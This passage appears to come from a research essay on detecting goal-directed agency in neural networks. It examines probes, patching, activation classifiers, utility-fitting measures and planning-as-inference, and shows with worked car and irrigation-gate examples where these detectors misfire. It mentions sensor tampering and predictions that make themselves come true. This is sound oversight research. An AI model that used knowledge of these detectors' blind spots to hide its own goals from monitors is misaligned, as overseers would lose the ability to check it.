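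Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information out of a network's activations. It predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play, which they say one might call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela does consider several lines and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead.

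Finding look-ahead does not show that it decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on puzzles whose solutions Leela "forgets", to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead.

Leela is also an awkward example of an agent. Jenner and colleagues note that this version was trained by supervised learning on tree searches that an earlier model had run. It was therefore trained to predict what a search would choose given the board, which is an inference problem in form. This makes Leela the nearest thing to an observed case of a look-ahead detector triggering on an inference network. Whether that is a false alarm depends on how one labels a network that has learned to predict winning moves.

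Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares, gives clearer cases. A careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned to play by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. The network updates its internal state three times before each move. The researchers count the network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

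Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's state to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the decoded plans predicted the player's later moves more accurately.

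They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the network's state so that it would encode the long route. The network solved the level by the long route in 56% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer and the type of level. When they added random directions of similar size instead, it did so in 4% to 34% of attempts.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network forms a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also learned to pace in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network builds its plans. Certain channels of its state store the direction in which a box at each square will move. Learned connections extend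 these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle adds negative values, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another can form.

This looks much like message passing, where local updates carry numbers in both directions along the links of a diagram. The similarity suggests the same tests would find "plans" in a network that only performs inference.

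In the chain of alternator, battery and headlights, the alternator receives the message (0.82, 0.26) when the headlights are dim, and its probability of being faulty is 0.44. A probe that read this message could predict the network's answer before the network had finished computing it. If a tester patches in the message from a run with bright headlights, (0.18, 0.74), the alternator's probability of being faulty drops to 0.06 and its log odds fall by 2.56, a larger effect than Jenner and colleagues measured in Leela. The size of a patching effect therefore can't show whether the patched activation held a plan or a belief.

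Patching has a less lasting effect on the other two inference methods. In the gradient-ascent run for the clicking car, variational inference gives the battery a probability of 0.685 after three updates. If a tester patches in the state from a car that did not click, the probability drops to 0.315. The algorithm still has the evidence of clicking, so further updates raise the probability again. Three updates later, it is 0.60 in the patched run and 0.75 in an untouched run. In the two-cause Metropolis sampler, swapping the current hypothesis changes the battery's probability three steps later by less than 0.02. A patching test would probably flag variational inference partway through its run, but might miss a sampler that mixes quickly.

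Inference is even harder to tell from agency when a network makes inferences about an agent. A network that watches someone else play Sokoban and forecasts the moves has to represent those moves, so Bush's probes would find them, probably more accurately after each update. Adding the direction for the long route would change the forecast. The network wouldn't move any boxes, but the internal evidence could look the same as in a network that plays the game. LawZero's Predictor will often be in this position, because its work includes forecasting the consequences of actions.

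One experiment decoded both kinds of content from the same network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and had it walk to a goal square. One set of probes recovered what each cell contained with about 70% accuracy. Another recovered the model's next action with 66.5% accuracy once the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing.

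The recovered maps were blurred, and the blur explained many of the model's errors. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. Probes could therefore decode both the model's beliefs and its plans, and the experimenters knew which was which because they had chosen what to train each probe on. Someone who probes an unfamiliar network for "plans" can't be sure that the result isn't a belief instead.

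Arghal and colleagues also found that patching a single layer had no effect at the positions where they had trained their probes. The model's actions changed only when they patched all layers at once, and only at certain positions. A detector that relies on patching one layer could therefore pass both an agent and an inference network.

### Classifiers trained on activations

A developer who can't specify what a goal looks like inside a network can instead train a classifier on examples. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera trained one on activations from language models they had fine-tuned with either sparse or dense loss functions. A sparse loss gives feedback rarely, for example only on the final result, while a dense loss gives it at many steps. The classifier got better at detecting which kind of loss a model had learned from as the number of training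 steps increased. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard say the method treats sparsity as the mark of goal-directedness.

Inference networks can be trained with a sparse or a dense loss. A developer could score a car-diagnosis network only on its final answer after 20 updates, which is sparse, or on its answer after every update, which is dense. If the classifier has learned to recognize sparse training, it may flag the first version and pass the second, even though neither has preferences about what happens to the car.

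Better examples wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on agents, which search and have goals, and on simple networks, which do neither. The classifier can't learn from these examples which difference matters. To see what it would do with an inference network, we can describe each network by two measurements. The first equals a if the network searches and 0 if it doesn't. The second equals 1 if the network has a goal and 0 if it doesn't. Agents are at (a, 1), simple networks at (0, 0), and inference networks at (a, 0).

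A standard linear classifier draws its boundary halfway between the two groups it has seen. A network at (x, y) sets off the alarm if

a·x + y > (a² + 1) / 2

For the inference network, the left side is a², so the classifier flags it whenever a is greater than 1, meaning that searching affects the activations more strongly than having a goal does. The value of a is unknown for real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. The remedy is to include networks that search without goals among the training examples.

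### Fitting a utility function to behaviour

The detectors described so far need access to a network's activations. Others use only behaviour, and are based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to attribute goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation with Bayes' rule. They compare two explanations of a sequence of actions. A device reacts to its current situation according to fixed habits. An agent picks the best action for some goal, apart from occasional errors. If the two explanations start out equally probable, then

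P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. Each score below is the negative logarithm of the probability of the behaviour under an explanation, so a lower score means a better fit.

| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
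| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

The detector of Orseau and colleagues would probably classify a diagnostic network as an agent. Suppose the network names the more probable cause of each breakdown, and a tester gives it ten cars that click and ten that don't. It always names the battery when there is clicking and the starter when there isn't. In the device model, each situation has its own unknown probabilities for the two answers, and the probability of getting the same given answer n times in a row is 1/(n + 1). Two situations with ten cases each give 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. In the agent model, a single error rate covers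 all situations, so 20 correct choices in a row have probability 1/21. If the only goal under consideration is to name the faulty part, the probability of "agent" is 121/142, or 85%.

With ten kinds of evidence and ten cases of each, the odds in favour of "agent" rise to about 257 million to one. This happens because the agent can use Bayes' rule to work out the best answer in every situation, whereas the device has to learn each habit separately. Orseau and colleagues recognized a similar danger, that everything might look like an agent under one choice of prior, and suggested penalizing agents to compensate. A validator could also add a device that computes the most probable cause and makes occasional errors. This device would fit the network's answers exactly as well as the agent does, so the test would no longer give a reason to favour either.

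MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare behaviour with a random choice instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, starts from a candidate utility function. It predicts that the system will choose option d with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d), where β sets how reliably the system pursues that utility. For a single decision among n options, the measure is

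MEG = max over β of E[ log P_β(d | observations) − log(1/n) ]

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing uniformly. In one example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and steps one way. If it steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, its MEG for getting cheese is 0.19. If it always does, its MEG is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 and the maximum for a choice between two options. In tests on a small grid with a cliff, MEG fell towards zero as the policy became more random. It also fell when the goal area was larger, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

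The mouse's situation has the same structure as a diagnosis. Suppose the owner replaces whichever part the network names, and the candidate goal is "the car gets repaired". Replacing the battery is more likely to repair the car if it clicks, and replacing the starter is more likely to repair it if it is silent. A network that names the most probable cause always makes the better choice, so it gets 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. A network that samples its answer from the posterior makes the better choice 80% of the time and gets 0.19. Neither network computes anything about repairs. Their answers serve this goal because accurate diagnoses tend to be useful when people act on them.

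A network that reports probabilities can score higher still. Suppose it reports r, a probability for each cause, and take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true cause as its utility. This is the log score, a standard way to grade forecasts. With p as the posterior, the expected score is

Σ p(h) log r(h) = −entropy(p) − KL(p ‖ r)

The entropy does not depend on the report, and the divergence is zero only when r equals p, so reporting the exact posterior is the unique best policy for this utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a uniquely optimal policy gets the highest possible MEG, which for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options. If the network can report 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 for the battery, and correctly reports 0.8 after clicking and 0.2 after silence, its MEG is ln 9, or 2.20. By this measure, the network is over three times as goal-directed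 as a mouse that always reaches the cheese. The closer any predictor comes to the true posterior, the better the log score explains its reports.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs if the class of utilities is flexible enough. They recommend measuring it towards other variables, such as states of the environment. They also prove that MEG is zero for any utility that depends only on things the system can't affect.

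This rules out the log score and gives the right result for a network whose reports nobody sees. It doesn't help with the repaired car, because repairs are part of the environment and the network's answers affect them. The descriptions "names the probable cause" and "gets the car repaired" predict the same answers until someone changes the effects of those answers.

### Changing an internal target

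Many hand-written searches store their target separately from the search procedure. A programmer can reverse the evaluation function in a chess program, and the same tree search will then look for ways to lose. If a trained network has this structure, a tester might be able to redirect the whole search by finding the activations that hold the target and overwriting them. This property, called retargetability, is appealing as a sign of agency because a fixed set of habits would lack it.

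Inference has a changeable target too. A diagnostic network looks for hypotheses with a high value of

log p(h) + log p(x | h)

and the evidence x has the same position in this formula as a goal has in a planner's. Overwriting "clicking" with "silence" takes the battery's probability from 0.8 to 0.2, while the rest of the machinery works as before. For the version of Marino and colleagues' network that works from its reconstruction errors, the data are a target in the most literal sense.

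Even in a real agent, the target and the evidence may be hard to separate. The Sokoban player's input includes the target squares on the board, and GPT-OSS-20B's input included a map with the position of its goal, so moving the goal in either case also changes the network's beliefs about the grid.

A tester could check whether the overwrite also changes the network's other predictions. Suppose dim headlights have probability 0.9 with a flat battery and 0.1 with a faulty starter. After the tester overwrites "clicking" with "silence", the predicted probability of dim headlights should fall from 0.74 to 0.26, because the network now gives a flat battery a lower probability. Overwriting a goal should change what a network chooses but not this prediction. The check is only a proposal, and it would fail for a network that stored its goal as a prediction of its own success.

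### Is there anything to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their example, a mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might still run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. All of these goals fit the same run, and each further detail adds another possible goal. They conclude that a measure of fit describes the relation between a system and the framework someone has chosen for modelling it.

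They do not think looking inside a network solves this. Different networks may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Part of a goal may also be outside the system. For example, a mouse may look only for something yellow and still be searching for cheese.

To test whether goals leave a readable trace, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result. The experiment also provides little evidence about activations, which Xu and Rivera used, or about telling agents from inference networks, since both tasks were plain classification.

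The car example supports part of their argument. Its diagnostic network counts as an excellent forecaster, a dedicated mechanic's assistant or a simple rule about clicking, depending on which model the tester fits. Orseau and colleagues would accept this, because they call their definition relative and their probability subjective. MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat MEG as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides.

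But a detector's user can do without an objective measure of goals if she knows how often the detector flags networks built to search over outcomes and how often it flags networks built not to. These give the detector's ordinary error rates, which don't depend on settling what a mouse wants. Descriptions that fit the same behaviour can also imply different results in an experiment. For example, if naming the battery started to prevent repairs, a network that aimed at repairs would stop naming it, while one that reports the probable cause would keep naming it.

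Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Their objection still limits what a validation can establish. Finding every planted optimizer shows that a detector works on the goals its developers thought to plant, but it may still miss other kinds of goals or goals that a network stores differently.

### Expected alarms

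The error rates on inference are unknown partly because none of these studies used a trained network that searches hard for an explanation as a comparison case. Jenner and colleagues compared Leela with a network that had random weights. Bush and colleagues used random directions and the raw board, and Arghal and colleagues compared plan decoding with guessing. Orseau and colleagues used a triangle that circled, followed walls or wandered, and MacDermott and colleagues used increasingly random policies. These comparisons can still show that a signal is not noise.

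In the table, "observed" means researchers have reported the signal in a trained network, and "derived" means the prediction follows from the method or the car calculations. The table lists the squared-error result of von Oswald and colleagues under variational inference, the most closely related column.

| Detector | Variational inference | Message passing | MCMC | Amortized inference in one pass |
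|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of search | Alarm (observed for gradient descent on squared error, otherwise derived) | Alarm if repeated refinement is enough (derived) | Alarm (derived) | Alarm if narrowing the options is enough (derived) |
| Probes and patching for future moves | Alarm, though the effect of patching fades with further updates (derived) | Alarm (derived) | Patching may raise no alarm if the sampler mixes quickly (derived) | Alarm (observed in Leela, if it counts as an inference network) |
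| Classifier trained on activations | Depends on the training examples (derived) | Depends on the training examples (derived) | Depends on the training examples (derived) | Depends on the training examples (derived) |
| Utility function fitted to behaviour | Alarm if the answers are accurate (derived) | Alarm if the answers are accurate (derived) | Alarm, but weaker if the output is a single sample (derived) | Alarm if the answers are accurate (derived) |
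| Changing an internal target | Alarm if the tester overwrites evidence (derived) | Alarm if the tester overwrites evidence (derived) | Alarm if the tester overwrites evidence (derived) | Alarm if the tester overwrites evidence (derived) |

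## How search over explanations differs from search over outcomes

Researchers have been writing planning problems as inference problems for more than twenty years. In some of their formulations, planning a route and diagnosing a fault use identical computations, even though they are different activities.

### Goals in the place of evidence

An irrigation gate has two settings, left and right. A field floods with probability 0.8 when the gate is set to left and 0.2 when it is set to right. These and all later numbers for the gate are invented.

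A monitoring station that can't see the gate has to infer its setting, and starts by giving each setting a probability of 0.5. A sensor in the field then sends a reading that is nine times likelier if the field is flooded than if it is dry. In belief propagation, the sensor's factor sends the message (9, 1), for flooded and dry. The factor linking the field to the gate turns this into a message about the gate:

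left: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4

right: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The priors are equal, so the posterior probability of left is 7.4/10, or 0.74.

Now suppose that a controller operates the gate and has a goal for the field. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities. His method computes the posterior over actions, given that the system reaches its goal state within a fixed number of steps. If the goal is a flood, the posterior probability of left is 0.8, the same as an observer would infer on finding the field flooded.

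Many goals are a matter of more or less, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to include them. He adds a yes-or-no variable to each time step, which records whether that step was "optimal", and sets its probability to

p(optimal | state, action) = exp(r)

where r is the reward. The controller then computes the posterior over its actions as if it had observed that every step was optimal. Since exp(r) has to be a probability, r can't be positive, but subtracting a constant from every reward solves that without changing the result. Levine adds that one can also drop the extra variable and simply multiply by exp(r).

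Suppose the controller's reward r is ln 9 higher for a flooded field than for a dry one. Then exp(r) is nine times as large for flooded as for dry, so the reward's factor sends the message (9, 1). The next factor turns this into 7.4 and 2.6, and the controller opens left with probability 0.74. These numbers all match the station's. Subtracting the constant gives the reward the form of a sensor that always responds to a flood and also responds to one dry field in nine.

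The logarithms of the two messages about the gate are 2.00 and 0.96. In the station, they measure how well each setting explains the reading. In the controller, they are what Levine calls soft value functions, which measure how much reward each setting can lead to.

Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, describes goals as "mental observations" of future events. For example, someone walks past an advertisement for ice cream and imagines eating one. Inference then fills in the steps between now and the ice cream, as it would fill in the causes of something she had really seen. Toussaint points out that inference treats actions and perceptions alike, so to produce behaviour he has to add the assumption that the person carries out an action once its posterior stands out from the alternatives.

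Engineers use the same construction to turn estimators into controllers. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) starts with a model that tracks a system's state, then extends it into the future by adding priors over the controls and a distribution of preferred observations. Ordinary inference on the extended model produces the control actions, with no explicit reward function.

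### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

The messages also imply that if the gate is on left, the field is flooded with probability 7.2/7.4, or 0.97. This number is correct for the station, because the sensor reading is evidence about the field, but incorrect for the controller, because opening left floods the field with probability 0.8 however much the controller values a flood. The controller's error is larger when the gate is on right, where the implied probability is 0.69 and the true one is 0.2.

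Levine calls the resulting values optimistic. The controller acts as if it could influence the water as well as the gate, so it takes bad risks. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, while another gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The first has weight e⁵, or about 148. The second has weight 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9, or about 2,204, so the controller chooses it 94% of the time, although its expected reward is only 1.

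Levine's remedy holds the probabilities of flooding at their true values and lets inference change only the controller's choice. For a single decision, the controller then takes a softmax over expected reward, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(expected reward). It takes the gamble 2% of the time. For the gate, the expected rewards are 0.8 ln 9 = 1.76 and 0.2 ln 9 = 0.44, and the controller opens left with probability 0.79. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes this as the prevailing way to treat planning as inference, with the probability of a whole policy proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward.

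The gap between the two versions grows with the reward. If the reward for a flood were ln 1,000,000, the softmax version would open left more than 99.9% of the time. The first version would never do so more than 80% of the time, because even if the field certainly flooded, the gate may have been on right.

| Calculation | Probability of left |
|---|---|
| The station infers the setting from the reading | 0.74 |
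| The controller treats exp(reward) as evidence | 0.74 |
| The controller conditions on a flood | 0.80 |
| The controller takes a softmax over expected reward | 0.79 |
| The controller maximizes expected reward | 1.00 |

Planning is equivalent to ordinary inference only under some formulations. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared several types of inference by writing each as a variational problem. All the types share one term, which favours probable and rewarding sequences of events, but they differ in which entropies they add to it. Computing a full posterior adds the entropy of both states and actions, while finding the single most probable sequence adds none. Planning adds only the entropy of the states, and when outcomes are random this matches none of the standard types.

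The mismatch arises because a planner picks its second action separately for each state that the first might lead to, so it maximizes over actions inside a sum over states. Standard inference either sums over everything, maximizes over everything, or does all its summing before it maximizes. With the gate, there is only one decision and no outcome to observe before making it, so the difference disappears.

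A detector that looks for these differences can treat 0.79 as some evidence of a controller, but not as proof. Levine shows that his remedy is itself a restricted form of variational inference. A station that had to keep its flooding probabilities at 0.8 and 0.2 while it explained the reading would also report 0.79. That would be a poor approximation to 0.74, and a well-trained station has no reason to use it.

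Repeating the inference in a loop isn't a clearer sign of agency. Toussaint found that one pass of inference doesn't give the best policy for a long task, because the best action now depends on what the controller will do later. He therefore alternates between inference under the current policy and improving that policy. Statisticians routinely use the same procedure, called expectation–maximization, to fit models to data.

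### The duality between estimation and control

The connection between the two problems predates all of this work. Rudolf Kalman introduced a filter for tracking a moving system from noisy measurements, and showed in the same paper that its equations also solve a control problem when the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic. Todorov's *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008) gives a version that works for many other systems.

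On the estimation side, let b(x) be the probability of all the measurements from now on, given that the system is in state x. On the control side, let v(x) be the cost that the best controller expects to pay from state x onwards, and let z(x) = exp(−v(x)). They satisfy

b(x) = p(y | x) Σ p(x′ | x) b(x′)

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) Σ p(x′ | x) z(x′)

where y is the current measurement, q(x) is the cost of being in state x, and the sums run over possible next states x′. The two equations are the same whenever q(x) = −log p(y | x). A state that makes the measurement improbable is then a costly state to be in.

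The second equation holds only for a controller that chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between those probabilities and the ones the system would follow if left alone. This controller would put the gate on left with probability 0.74. It would also push the water, raising the probability of a flood from 0.8 to 0.97. The figure that was wrong for the ordinary gate controller is correct for this one. If it were penalized for moving the gate and couldn't affect the water, its best choice would be to put the gate on left with probability 0.79.

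Todorov also proves that the most probable sequence of hidden states, given the observations, is the optimal path in a matching control problem. *A Bayesian view on motor control and planning* notes that message passing, a method from inference, can solve logic puzzles, and that graph-cutting methods from optimization can solve inference problems.

But Todorov's duality matches the general estimation problems that people usually study with only a restricted class of control problems. He conjectures that control problems outside this class may have no estimation counterpart. If a detector found a computation that solves a control problem but no estimation problem, that would be evidence of planning, though weaker evidence in a network that forecasts what planners do.

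### What internals alone cannot settle

Suppose that the station and the controller run the same program on the same numbers, and a detector sees only those numbers. It has to treat the two alike, so

P(alarm | controller) = P(alarm | station)

If the detector catches 90% of such controllers, it also raises false alarms on 90% of such stations. Moving its threshold changes both rates together, and collecting more activations doesn't help.

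This result is a derivation and applies only when the internals match exactly. Two networks that learned these jobs separately would probably store their numbers differently, so a classifier might tell that pair apart but fail on the next pair.

The station and the controller share a calculation but differ in two ways outside it. The 9 can come from evidence or preference, and the output can be connected to a display or to the gate itself. This gives four possible combinations.

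| | The output goes to a display | The output sets a gate |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 comes from a sensor | A report of where the gate is | A second gate that copies the first |
| The 9 comes from a preference | A wishful report | A controller |

The copying gate acts on the world and may flood a field, but its score would be the same if the field stayed dry. The wishful report is biased towards left because a flood would be welcome, but reporting left does not help cause one. Of the four, only the controller searches over outcomes, because it scores its outputs by what they cause.

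An output that is only displayed can still cause harm, because people may act on what they read. If a farmer moves the gate whenever the station reports left, the report affects the field. Fornasiere and colleagues discuss this problem, usually called performative prediction. An estimator that ignores the effects of its own predictions will make systematic errors, but one that accounts for them could choose predictions that make themselves come true. To find out whether a network chooses predictions this way, a tester has to change what its output causes and see whether the output changes.

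### When internals still help

The station and the controller match exactly, so a tester can't find the source of the 9 by comparing them, but she may be able to trace it if she can see more of the network. If she disconnects the sensor, the station's message becomes (1, 1) and its answer returns to 0.5, but a controller whose preference is stored in its weights still opens left with probability 0.74.

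This works only if she knows what the inputs mean. A controller might receive its goal as an instruction, and then its 9 would also disappear when that input is removed. A 9 that stays in the weights could belong to a prior rather than a preference, because the station may have learned that this field floods far more often than the gate alone would suggest.

She can check that explanation against what happens in the field. Both systems' internal numbers imply a 0.9 probability that the field floods. When the station receives its reading, the field is flooded 90% of the time. When the controller runs the gate, the field floods with probability 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or 0.64. The controller's prediction is too high because it treats the desired outcome as evidence. This check would miss the softmax controller, which keeps the flooding probabilities at their true values and correctly predicts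 a 67% chance of flooding.

Timing can also help tell the two apart, because a sensor's factor applies to something that has already happened, while a reward's factor usually applies to something that hasn't. But a forecaster asked "if the field floods tomorrow, where was the gate?" also treats a future event as an observation.

In a large network, tracing a score to its source may be too hard even if the trace exists. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has studied a closely related problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Suppose a system predicts that its sensors will show happy people. The people may really be happy, or someone may have tampered with the sensors. Either mechanism could lead to the same prediction, and ARC would like a test that tells them apart without an unmanageable amount of computation.

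Its hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and seeing whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes for every a because of a coincidence. Subtracting one from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone with only the Fermat test couldn't tell whether a number passed because it was prime or because of a coincidence like this. Mathematicians didn't have better tests until the 1970s, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive those tests automatically from the Fermat test.

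ARC's author knows of no two clearly distinct mechanisms that can't be told apart by a known efficient test. But he guesses there is only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. He argues that if no efficient test exists, interpretability doesn't help either, however well people understand the network in other respects.

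In the gate example, the station and the controller have the same mechanism, so examining the calculation reveals no difference between them. ARC's problem is a separate obstacle, which arises when the mechanisms differ but finding the difference takes too much computation.

### LawZero's criterion: breaking a symmetry

The gate illustrates how several proposed accounts of agency differ. Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that breaks an a priori symmetry by preferring one outcome to another. They add that holding a goal requires a choice between that goal and plausible alternatives, such as its negation.

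The gate's controller fits this description. It could just as well have valued a dry field by ln 9, in which case it would open left with probability 0.26. No fact about the field makes either preference a mistake. If someone reversed the station's 9 in the same way and left the sensor alone, the station would also report 0.26, but it would be wrong. Counting how often the reading comes from flooded and dry fields would prove this. The sensor breaks the symmetry in the station's case, so the criterion correctly passes the station.

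A station that uses the wrong number is harder to classify. Suppose the reading is only three times likelier from a flooded field, so the correct posterior is 0.65, but the station uses 9 and reports 0.74. The extra factor of 3 works just like the double weight that, for Fornasiere and colleagues, gives a classifier a preference. But the station may simply have learned from an unrepresentative sample of fields. Deciding between bias and preference requires knowing how training produced the station's number.

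Fornasiere and colleagues say that a language model trained to match a body of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor of that text, but that people can easily make it goal-directed by placing it in a scaffold, without changing its weights. Under this criterion, a judgment about a network's weights may not hold for the system that contains them.

### Active inference: one objective for both

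Active inference began as a theory of how brains work, and engineers now also use it to design controllers. It treats perception and action as two ways of reducing variational free energy, which is the negative of the ELBO. Perception changes the system's beliefs to fit its sensory input, while action changes the world until that input matches what the system predicted.

This theory represents goals as beliefs about what will happen. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a softmax to turn each outcome's value into a prior probability, which for the gate gives 0.9 for flooded and 0.1 for dry, and acknowledges that such beliefs "are not motivationally neutral". *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) contrasts this with Levine's approach, which keeps an accurate model of the world and conditions it on high reward. An active-inference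 system instead has one model, deliberately biased to predict desired outcomes too often. An investigator looking for a separate store of goals in such a system might find only inaccurate beliefs.

If reducing free energy were the criterion, the station and the controller would both count as agents, or neither would. But active inference scores future actions with a different quantity, the expected free energy:

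G(action) = −E[ log p̃(outcome) ] − expected information gain

where p̃ is the biased prior. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) associates the first term with extrinsic value, because it favours desired outcomes, and the second with intrinsic value, because it favours actions that will teach the system something.

For the gate, the first term is 0.54 for left and 1.86 for right. If the controller can observe the field afterwards, the expected information gain is 0.50 nats for either setting, so G is 0.04 for left and 1.36 for right. A controller that chooses in proportion to exp(−G) then opens left with probability 0.79, the same as under the softmax over expected reward. If only one setting let the controller observe the field, the second term would favour that setting.

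The station computes nothing like expected free energy (G), because its reading has already arrived and it has no action to choose. G is therefore a more promising sign of agency than free energy. But Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, show that even G can be expressed within ordinary variational inference by adding the right entropy terms. One term penalizes uncertainty about actions, which turns inference into planning, and others make the system seek information. On three small grid worlds, planning with all of these terms worked better than planning without either kind.

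Evidence that a network computes these extra terms would suggest planning, but their absence would not rule it out. Nuijten and colleagues point out that without these terms, reducing free energy in a model that includes preferences is plain inference, and that engineers call it KL control when they use it to control something. The controller that opens left with probability 0.74 is an example of KL control.

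Some researchers object to blurring beliefs and desires in this way. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* separates them by direction of fit: a belief should change to match the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, replies that the division is unnecessary because desire can be a kind of inference about which actions to rely on. Even the standard textbook keeps a similar division. A review that shares its title, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, quotes it as giving inference both a descriptive and a prescriptive side.

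A validator can use direction of fit without settling whether the controller's goal counts as a belief, because the station and the controller respond differently to a dry field either way. The station lowers its probability that the gate is on left, while the controller, given another turn, is still more likely to open left.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Fornasiere and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, so their criterion need not give a yes or no. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, goes further by proposing to measure how far a system is from an ideal agent. His ideal agent combines curiosity with empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions can carry about the future. He concedes that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

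The gate's empowerment is 0.19 nats, the most information its setting can convey about whether the field will flood. This figure is the same whether the controller favours floods, favours dry fields, or picks the setting by tossing a coin. A station whose reports nobody reads has zero empowerment. Empowerment therefore measures what the output is connected to and does not show whether the score came from evidence or preference.

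A score can also come partly from evidence and partly from preference. Suppose a network receives a reading that is three times as likely if the field is flooded, and also assigns a value of ln 3 to a flood. The two factors multiply to 9, and the network puts left at 0.74. Half of its log-score comes from evidence and half from preference. Disconnecting the sensor would reveal this split, which can't be inferred from the 0.74 alone. The station would drop to 0.5 and the mixed network to 0.65, while the pure controller would stay at 0.74.

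## Testing the difference by changing what the output causes

A tester who disconnects one of a network's sensors has to know which inputs carry evidence. She can also change what the network's output causes. The controller opens the gate because of how that affects the field, so it should choose differently if its choices start to have different effects. The station should give the same report as long as its evidence stays the same.

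### Agents adapt when their actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits the definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues point out that a test that considers only what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

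The method starts from a causal diagram that pairs each variable with a mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can intervene on a variable once, for example by picking up a mouse and putting it on another square. She can also intervene on the variable's mechanism, which changes the rule for every trial and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change.

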